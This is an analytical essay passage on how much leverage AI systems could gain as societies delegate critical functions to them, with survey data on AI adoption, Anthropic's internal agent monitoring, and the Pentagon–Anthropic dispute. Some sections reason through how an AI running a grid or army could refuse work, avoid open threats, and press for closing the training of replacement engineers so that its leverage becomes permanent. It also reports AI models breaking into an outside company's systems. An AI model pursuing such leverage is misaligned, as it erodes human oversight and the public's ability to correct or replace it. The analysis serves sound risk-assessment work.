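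The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. The Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the company that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power over" the department. He said that if Anthropic didn't agree within three days, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

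Anthropic refused. On 27 February the government ordered agencies to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth gave the Pentagon six months to move to another provider. The next day the United States and Israel attacked Iran.

The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about whether this was leverage. The Pentagon said it would not let a supplier "insert itself into the chain of command", as KIOS's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reports. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the limits covered broad areas of use, not operational decisions, and that he wanted to avoid depriving troops of important tools in the middle of a war. So the company never threatened to cut off service suddenly, which would have hurt the most.

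Anthropic couldn't have carried out such a threat directly anyway. The court found that it had no access to the model once the department had deployed it, and that its restrictions were purely contractual. But it could have withheld future versions. The appeals court that later ruled for the Pentagon took this kind of influence into account. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the judges relied on the facts that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates.

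The Pentagon took longer than planned to replace Claude. In mid-March its chief AI officer said that just beginning the transition for operations in Iran would take more than a month (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). An internal memo allowed exemptions beyond six months for critical work with "no viable alternative" (Financial Express, *Anthropic can still be used by Trump's Pentagon*). On 10 September, two weeks after the deadline, Under Secretary Emil Michael said that about 90% of the work had moved (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). On 5 October, 220 days after the order, the department announced that it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

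Accounts conflict about the last stage. Michael said that Maven, the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence, had moved to other models "months ago". But people familiar with the matter told the BBC that Claude had been embedded in Maven, and that the department was still using Claude the week before the October announcement, including in operations against Iran. The BBC's report was republished as MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*.

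In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, a source close to Palantir, which runs Maven, says that installing a new model is simple. The delay came mostly from disconnecting Claude from other software, getting security approval for its replacements, and retraining people who had learned which of its answers to double-check.

Seven months is an imperfect measure of how long the Pentagon would have needed in an emergency, because Claude kept working throughout and units could take their time. If Claude had stopped overnight, the Pentagon might have skipped some steps and finished sooner, but it would have gone without the service in the meantime.

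Anthropic didn't get the agreement it wanted, and it risked losing a lot of business. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that Anthropic presented evidence of possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. In August the California court found that the punishment was unlawful retaliation, although it accepted that the department could choose its own suppliers. But in September the appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation by two votes to one. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that in November the government opposed Anthropic's request for a rehearing.

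Meanwhile, the department signed contracts with OpenAI, Google and xAI. Michael said that relying on a single model was a mistake regardless of the dispute. The arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin expected "minimal impacts" because it hadn't depended on any single supplier.

The dispute is reassuring evidence that a company has limited leverage over a powerful government, but it offers little evidence about AI systems with leverage of their own, because Claude wasn't a party to it. A system that could refuse orders in the middle of a war would have been able to stop work suddenly, which Anthropic could not do.

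### When breadth adds leverage, and when depth does

The Pentagon used Claude widely to summarise intelligence and help identify possible targets, but people passed the results up the chain of command. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, told Scientific American in March that Claude wasn't connected to anything that could fire a weapon. Its many connections made it slow to remove, but no single connection gave Claude or its maker an immediate veto.

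Gridland's dispatcher, by contrast, controls only one function, but its refusal would cause harm within minutes. Depth matters most at the start of a dispute, before people have had time to find a substitute. If they have no stocks and no trained crews, the dispatcher could win a large concession in a day, even if they could replace it within a month.

The more functions AI controls, the more its refusal to work costs, because more functions stop at once. Replacing the AI can also take longer, since the same engineers may have to rebuild every function. Suppose that losing one sector's AI costs $10 billion a year, that 1,000 engineers need a year to replace it, and that the country has 2,000 such engineers. If one sector loses its AI, the total cost is $10 billion. If ten sectors lose theirs, the engineers can restore only two a year, so the last two wait five years. The total cost is then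 $300 billion, so control of ten sectors gives thirty times as much bargaining power as control of one.

This calculation assumes some depth in every sector. In Clerkland, a refusal would only be a nuisance, and people rarely give up anything important to avoid a nuisance.

### Could a concession become permanent?

Most concessions can be undone. Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme in 2015, partly because of financial sanctions such as cutting its banks off from SWIFT, and the banks were then able to reconnect. But both sides had kept the means to go back on the deal. The United States left it in 2018, and within a few years Iran was enriching uranium well beyond the agreed limits.

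The concessions to worry about are those that increase the holder's leverage by reducing $r$, the rate at which people build a substitute. An AI that ran the grid might ask the government to close a training course for engineers or cancel a contract with a second supplier. Either would do little harm compared with a blackout. But if $r$ fell to zero, the gap would never close, and the AI could repeat the threat indefinitely. China didn't ask the United States to stop opening mines, but if it had and the United States had agreed, the truce would have been far harder to reverse.

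Medieval England shows how repeated payments can end badly. According to the *Anglo-Saxon Chronicle*, the English paid Viking fleets £10,000 to leave in 991, £24,000 in 1002 and £48,000 in 1012. The Danish king Sweyn took the English throne in 1013, and his son Cnut later ruled for almost two decades. Historians doubt the exact sums, and England had other weaknesses, but the money seems to have encouraged larger fleets without making the country any better at fighting them. However, an English king was back on the throne by 1042.

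There are good reasons to think people would resist. Reagan accepted years of understaffed control towers, and Germany did without most of its Russian gas. When Hegseth announced the break with Anthropic, he said that soldiers would "never be held hostage" by technology companies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026). Open threats make people angry and more willing to pay for substitutes that they previously thought wasteful. A demand to close the engineers' course would also make the AI's intentions obvious, and other countries could keep their own courses open.

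An AI that understood this would avoid making threats. It might not need any, because Gridland let its engineers retire just to save money. When people voluntarily give up their substitutes for the AI, nothing prompts them to resist, and they may discover how much leverage it has only when they first disagree with it.

Resisting an AI might also be harder than the historical cases suggest. The controllers and Anthropic were both subject to the laws of the government they were bargaining with, which could dismiss the controllers and ban the company's products. China was not subject to the laws of the government it was bargaining with, and it got at least some of what it wanted. Three cases are too few to prove a rule, but it makes sense that a party has more bargaining power when the other side can't punish it under its own laws. An AI that controlled only the power grid would be in the same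 position as the controllers for as long as people commanded the police and the army. If it also controlled armed forces, people could no longer punish it for refusing to cooperate, and it could stop them from training its replacements.

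## How far delegation to AI has gone

No country is known to have handed its power grid to AI, as Gridland has, or its army, as Fortland has. It is hard to tell how close real countries are, because the good statistics measure how widely AI is used rather than how much is delegated to it. Official statistics agencies regularly ask firms whether they use AI, but the most detailed figures on delegation come from an AI company describing its own research.

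### How many firms use AI

The US Census Bureau asks a rotating sample of about 1.2 million businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. It reworded the question in November 2025, so older answers aren't comparable with newer ones. Under the new wording, about 18% of businesses were using AI at the end of 2025. The share stayed between 17% and 20% until early May 2026, according to the Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). It had reached 22% by July, according to *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026), which Tran wrote for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis.

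AI use among firms has been close to what they predicted in late 2025. According to a government comparison reported by TechInformed, just over 20% of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it by the second quarter of 2026.

These shares count every firm equally, whatever its size. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, analysed a longer set of questions that the Census Bureau added for a few months. They found that 18% of firms use AI, or 32% when firms are weighted by employment. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, the share is 50% to 60%. Manufacturing, retail and wholesale firms use AI less. Within firms, AI is rarest in production, distribution and sourcing, the kinds of work that a self-sufficient set of machines would need most.

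Adoption is rising faster in parts of Europe. In Germany, 37% of firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2026, up from 26% a year earlier, according to the national statistics office's *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). In Finland, 55% of enterprises used AI in 2026, up 17 percentage points in a year, according to Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026). The latest figure for the whole European Union is 20% in 2025, up 6.5 percentage points, and national figures ranged from 5.2% in Romania to 42% in Denmark, as The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies* reports.

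Surveys give very different estimates of how widely AI is used. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that when 18% of American firms were using AI, about 41% of individuals in another survey said they used generative AI for work. Both figures could be right, since large firms employ more people and some staff use chatbots without telling their managers. In a Goldman Sachs survey, 86% of small-business owners used AI, but all the respondents had attended the bank's training programme. Changes over time within one survey are therefore more trustworthy than differences between surveys.

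### What the users hand over

A firm that uses AI hasn't necessarily delegated much to it. In the data from Bonney and colleagues, 66% of AI-using firms used it only to help with tasks that people still did. The other 34% used it to replace tasks, create new ones, or both. Since 18% of firms used AI, at most about 6% of all firms had replaced any task with it. Of the firms that had, 71% had replaced only a small number of tasks, so less than 2% of all firms had replaced more than that. The 6% and 2% figures are rough because only about one business in ten answered the survey, but both are far below 18%.

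Agents, which carry out several steps by themselves, come closer to delegation. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in May and June 2026. Among respondents at companies with more than $1 billion in revenue, 40% said their company was scaling agents in at least one function, up from 27% a year before. The share at smaller companies stayed at 22%. The numbers are much lower for any single function. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* gives 12% of all respondents for IT, 10% for software engineering and 3% for manufacturing. "Scaling" describes how widely a company has rolled out agents, and could include agents that ask permission before every step.

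A few surveys ask who makes the decisions. *1 in 4 European workplaces make decisions with algorithms and AI* (Desmarais, 2025) reported on the use of such tools for decisions that affect employees' working lives, though its headline could suggest that the tools themselves decide. A Eurobarometer poll of small and medium-sized European companies in October 2026 distinguished between tools that advise and tools that decide. *EU Survey Highlights Growing Use Of AI In European Companies* (dpa-AFX, 2026) reports that 42% used AI or software for managing staff, that most of these users said people made the decisions, and that only 2% reported full automation.

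Delegation is similarly limited in American small businesses. MH&L News' *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI* reports that in a survey for the US Chamber of Commerce Foundation, 6% of the workers who used AI said they automated workflows with minimal human involvement. Even in the Goldman Sachs group, where nearly everyone used AI, ANI's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations. Most of the economy is closer to Clerkland than to Gridland, and much of it delegates less to AI than Clerkland does.

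### AI research

AI companies have delegated more of their own work. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in October 2024 that AI wrote more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. The share has probably risen a lot since then. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's software in May, up from low single digits before February 2025.

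A share of code is a poor measure of delegation. If engineers kept writing as much as before and Claude wrote four times as much on top, its share would be 80%, though it would have taken over none of their work. Nor does writing the code mean deciding what it should do. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, which the company compares to Amdahl's law. If a fraction *p* of a job becomes instantaneous and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

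$$\frac{1}{1-p}.$$

With *p* at 40%, the job is finished only 1.7 times as fast. For now, the bottleneck is reassuring about how deeply the company has delegated work to AI, because it means people are still checking. But it also gives the company a strong reason to let AI do the checking.

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index meant to measure authority directly. It uses the research group Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI finds a problem, solves it and deploys the solution without human involvement. At AL3 the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work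 overall was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

Anthropic also described how it watches its agents, about 30,000 of which were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checks every action before it happens, and in August it blocked about one decision in 47,000, or more than 20,000 in all. A second monitor checks the records afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week for further automatic review, of which about 50 reach a human.

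Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that the second monitor flags one or two records in every thousand. That implies 50 to 100 million records a week, so this system sends people roughly one record in every one to two million. People see a larger share of the work than this, because engineers also review code and read results. Still, machines do nearly all the routine monitoring of AI at Anthropic, which is the dependence Carlsmith expected in AI supervision.

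The index could be too high or too low. Anthropic's own models did the rating from Slack messages and other internal documents, which may omit work that left no written record. Like the share of code, the index could rise because AI does extra tasks that nobody would otherwise have bothered to do. "Supervises" could also mean anything from reading every result to glancing at a summary.

Outside checks are scarce. METR, which tests what AI models can do, examined an earlier Anthropic report on the risks of automated research. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that staff surveys on this subject are hard to calibrate. It also objects that research could speed up a great deal before AI automates all of it, so the absence of any work at AL5 is less reassuring than it seems. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes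 the evidence as depending almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

OpenAI is also automating its research, and it wrote in September that more capable systems can become harder to monitor. If so, people may be able to check less of the AI work as AI leads more of it.

### Armed force, the grid and finance

For the non-laboratory functions most relevant to the critical-functions claim, governments have published more about what AI is permitted to do than about how it is used. The extent of delegation depends on whether AI advises people, acts with their approval, or acts alone.

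The American military's best-documented use of AI is for advice, which is how the Pentagon used Claude until this autumn. A 2023 Pentagon directive requires that people be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it doesn't require a person to approve each shot. Naval guns such as the Phalanx have been able to fire at incoming missiles without such approval since the 1980s, though they follow fixed rules. With some drones in Ukraine, an operator picks the target and software guides the drone for the last part of the flight, when jamming may have cut the radio link.

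Human approval of an AI system's recommendations can also be cursory. In an April 2024 report by the magazine *+972*, unnamed Israeli intelligence officers said they had sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each target marked by a system called Lavender. The Israeli army disputed this account and described the system as a database that analysts consult. If the officers were right, Lavender was officially only an advisory tool but in practice came close to making the decisions.

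The public evidence on nuclear weapons is a promise by Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, who agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of any decision to use them. Their statement doesn't cover the systems used to detect an attack or inform leaders. A country could therefore keep the promise and still be misled by a faulty warning system, as in one version of Critch's flash war.

On the power grid, software has acted alone for decades. It adjusts generators every few seconds and disconnects equipment within a fraction of a second, because no person could react in time. Nearly all of this software is conventional control engineering. Grid operators use machine learning mainly to forecast demand, sunshine and wind rather than to control equipment. In April 2025 PJM, the largest American grid operator, announced that it would use Google's AI to help process requests to connect new power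 stations, which is planning work. Some owners of large batteries let software trade electricity on its own, but each owner controls only a small part of the supply.

Finance has examples of all three. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority found in 2024 that 75% of the financial firms they surveyed used AI. Just over half of the uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. That 2% could still matter a lot if it included a large trading system. Trading programs buy and sell without approval, within limits that people set, though most are ordinary software rather than AI. In 2012 a faulty trading program at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes before staff could stop it.

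| Function | Main role of AI in the evidence above | Where software acts alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI research at Anthropic | Acts, while people supervise | No complete research cycle, though AI does most routine monitoring |
| Military decisions | Advises on intelligence and targets | Some drones near the target; missile defence, mostly by fixed rules |
| Nuclear command | Unknown for warning and analysis | None known for launch decisions |
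| Grid operation | Advises through forecasts and planning | Second-by-second control, mostly by conventional software; battery trading |
| Finance | Advises, or acts with some human involvement | Trading, and about 2% of AI uses in Britain in 2024 |

The last column shows why delegation to AI is hard to measure. A function can be heavily automated without AI in the modern sense, and people may have lost the ability to run it by hand long before anyone installs a learning system. When AI then replaces the old software, it takes over authority that people gave up years earlier. No adoption survey would count that as a large step, and the staff might not notice much change either.

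### What adoption surveys leave out

Suppose Gridland has 100,000 firms and only the grid operator uses AI. An accurate survey would report 0.001% adoption whether the AI decided which power stations to run or only made suggestions to three shifts of engineers, who made the decisions. Adoption surveys count the firms that use AI and don't measure how much the operator has handed over to it, which is Gridland's problem.

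Surveys could easily ask about authority, as Eurobarometer did. It is harder to find out how long overriding a system takes, because firms may not know. A manager might truthfully say that staff can stop the AI, even if they would first have to find the one administrator with the right password. Knight Capital's staff could also stop their software, but they took 45 minutes, which was far too long.

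Fallback capacity, a firm's ability to keep operating without AI, is the hardest thing to ask about. A firm that says it could manage may be thinking of people who left last year, and nobody would find out until the AI failed. AI's effect on skill also depends on practice, so two firms with the same software and the same number of staff may differ greatly in how well they could carry on. The British government's survey, *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, 2026), comes slightly closer to measuring this by covering how important AI tools are to the firms that use them. But a tool can be important because it raises profits or because the firm can't operate without it.

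Many firms use AI without written rules for it. Statistics Finland's *Tekoälyteknologioita käytti 55 % yrityksistä vuonna 2026* (2026) reports that 55% of Finnish firms use AI but only 27% have written rules or practices for it. A firm without a written procedure may still have an excellent informal one, but a regulator would have no document explaining how the firm would take the work back from AI.

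### A record of depth for AI research

A useful measure of the depth of delegation would keep its parts separate. Multiplying them into one score would let a good result on one part hide a terrible result on another. For example, a system that asks permission for every action would score as safe even if none of the remaining staff knew enough to refuse. The table reports each part separately for Anthropic's research, using the August figures where they exist.

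| What to record | Anthropic's AI research |
|---|---|
| Authority: how much of the work AI leads or does alone | It leads 26% and does none alone |
| Checks before an action | Automatic, on every action |
| Checks by people | About 50 escalated records a week, plus code review and other supervision of unknown thoroughness |
| Override time: from noticing a problem to stopping the AI | Usually seconds for the automatic monitor; not given for people stopping all 30,000 agents |
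| Restart time: how long until people could do the work without AI | Not given |
| Reserves: how long others could manage if the work stopped | Probably months or more |
| Independence: whether the checks would survive a fault in the AI | Not given |

AI research is much easier to pause than an electricity grid. If Anthropic's research stopped for three months, customers could go on using existing models, whereas a city can last only days without electricity. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that OpenAI paused some of its training this summer after its models had broken into an outside company's systems. A longer pause would mainly put a company behind its competitors. That wouldn't kill anyone, but it may be enough to stop the company from pausing.

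The gap in the last row is the most worrying because, if the monitors are versions of the model they monitor, they may miss the same things it does. Anthropic could test this by planting bad actions among the agents' work and counting how many the monitors miss and how many of those the human reviewers then catch.

Restart time is also easy to measure. A research team could work without Claude for two weeks and compare its output with what it usually finishes. Finishing only a third as much would be a nuisance. If the engineers could no longer navigate code that Claude had written, that would show a more serious dependence, which the 26% figure doesn't measure.

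For a grid, the most important entries in the same record would be restart time and reserves. It would include how many hours it would take to get the system running by hand, the date of the last full rehearsal, and how long hospitals and water pumps could last without grid power. A grid operator could fill in most of this today, whether or not it used any AI.

### Which is moving faster

Claude's share at the "leads" level rose by more than 25 percentage points in six months, while adoption by American firms rose by 4 points in eight months. Comparing percentage points is slightly misleading, because a technology often spreads slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. On the simplest such curve, the *odds*, *s*/(1 − *s*) for a share *s*, grow by a constant factor in each period, so the next table compares how much the odds grew.

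| Series | Change in share | Period | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's AI research that Claude leads | Under 1% to 26% | 6 months | More than 34 |
| Finnish firms using AI | 38% to 55% | 12 months | 2.0 |
| Large companies scaling agents (McKinsey) | 27% to 40% | 12 months | 1.8 |
| German firms using AI | 26% to 37% | 12 months | 1.7 |
| US firms using AI | 18% to 22% | 8 months | 1.3 |

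The gap would remain even if Anthropic's index were quite inaccurate. If Claude had actually led only 10% of the work in August, the odds would still have grown elevenfold in half a year. So in AI research at one company, which makes AI and has strong reasons to use it, authority is moving to AI much faster than AI is spreading through the economy.

That conclusion covers only the authority part of depth. The index doesn't measure how well Anthropic's researchers could work without Claude, so it's unclear whether their skills are fading. Other AI companies don't publish a comparable series, so they may be ahead of Anthropic or behind it.

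The evidence on armed force, nuclear command, the grid and finance consists of a few snapshots, rules and promises from different years. It suggests that AI still mostly advises in these areas, but it can't show how fast that is changing. If a country cut half its grid engineers this year because its new forecasting software worked so well, its adoption figures would not change.
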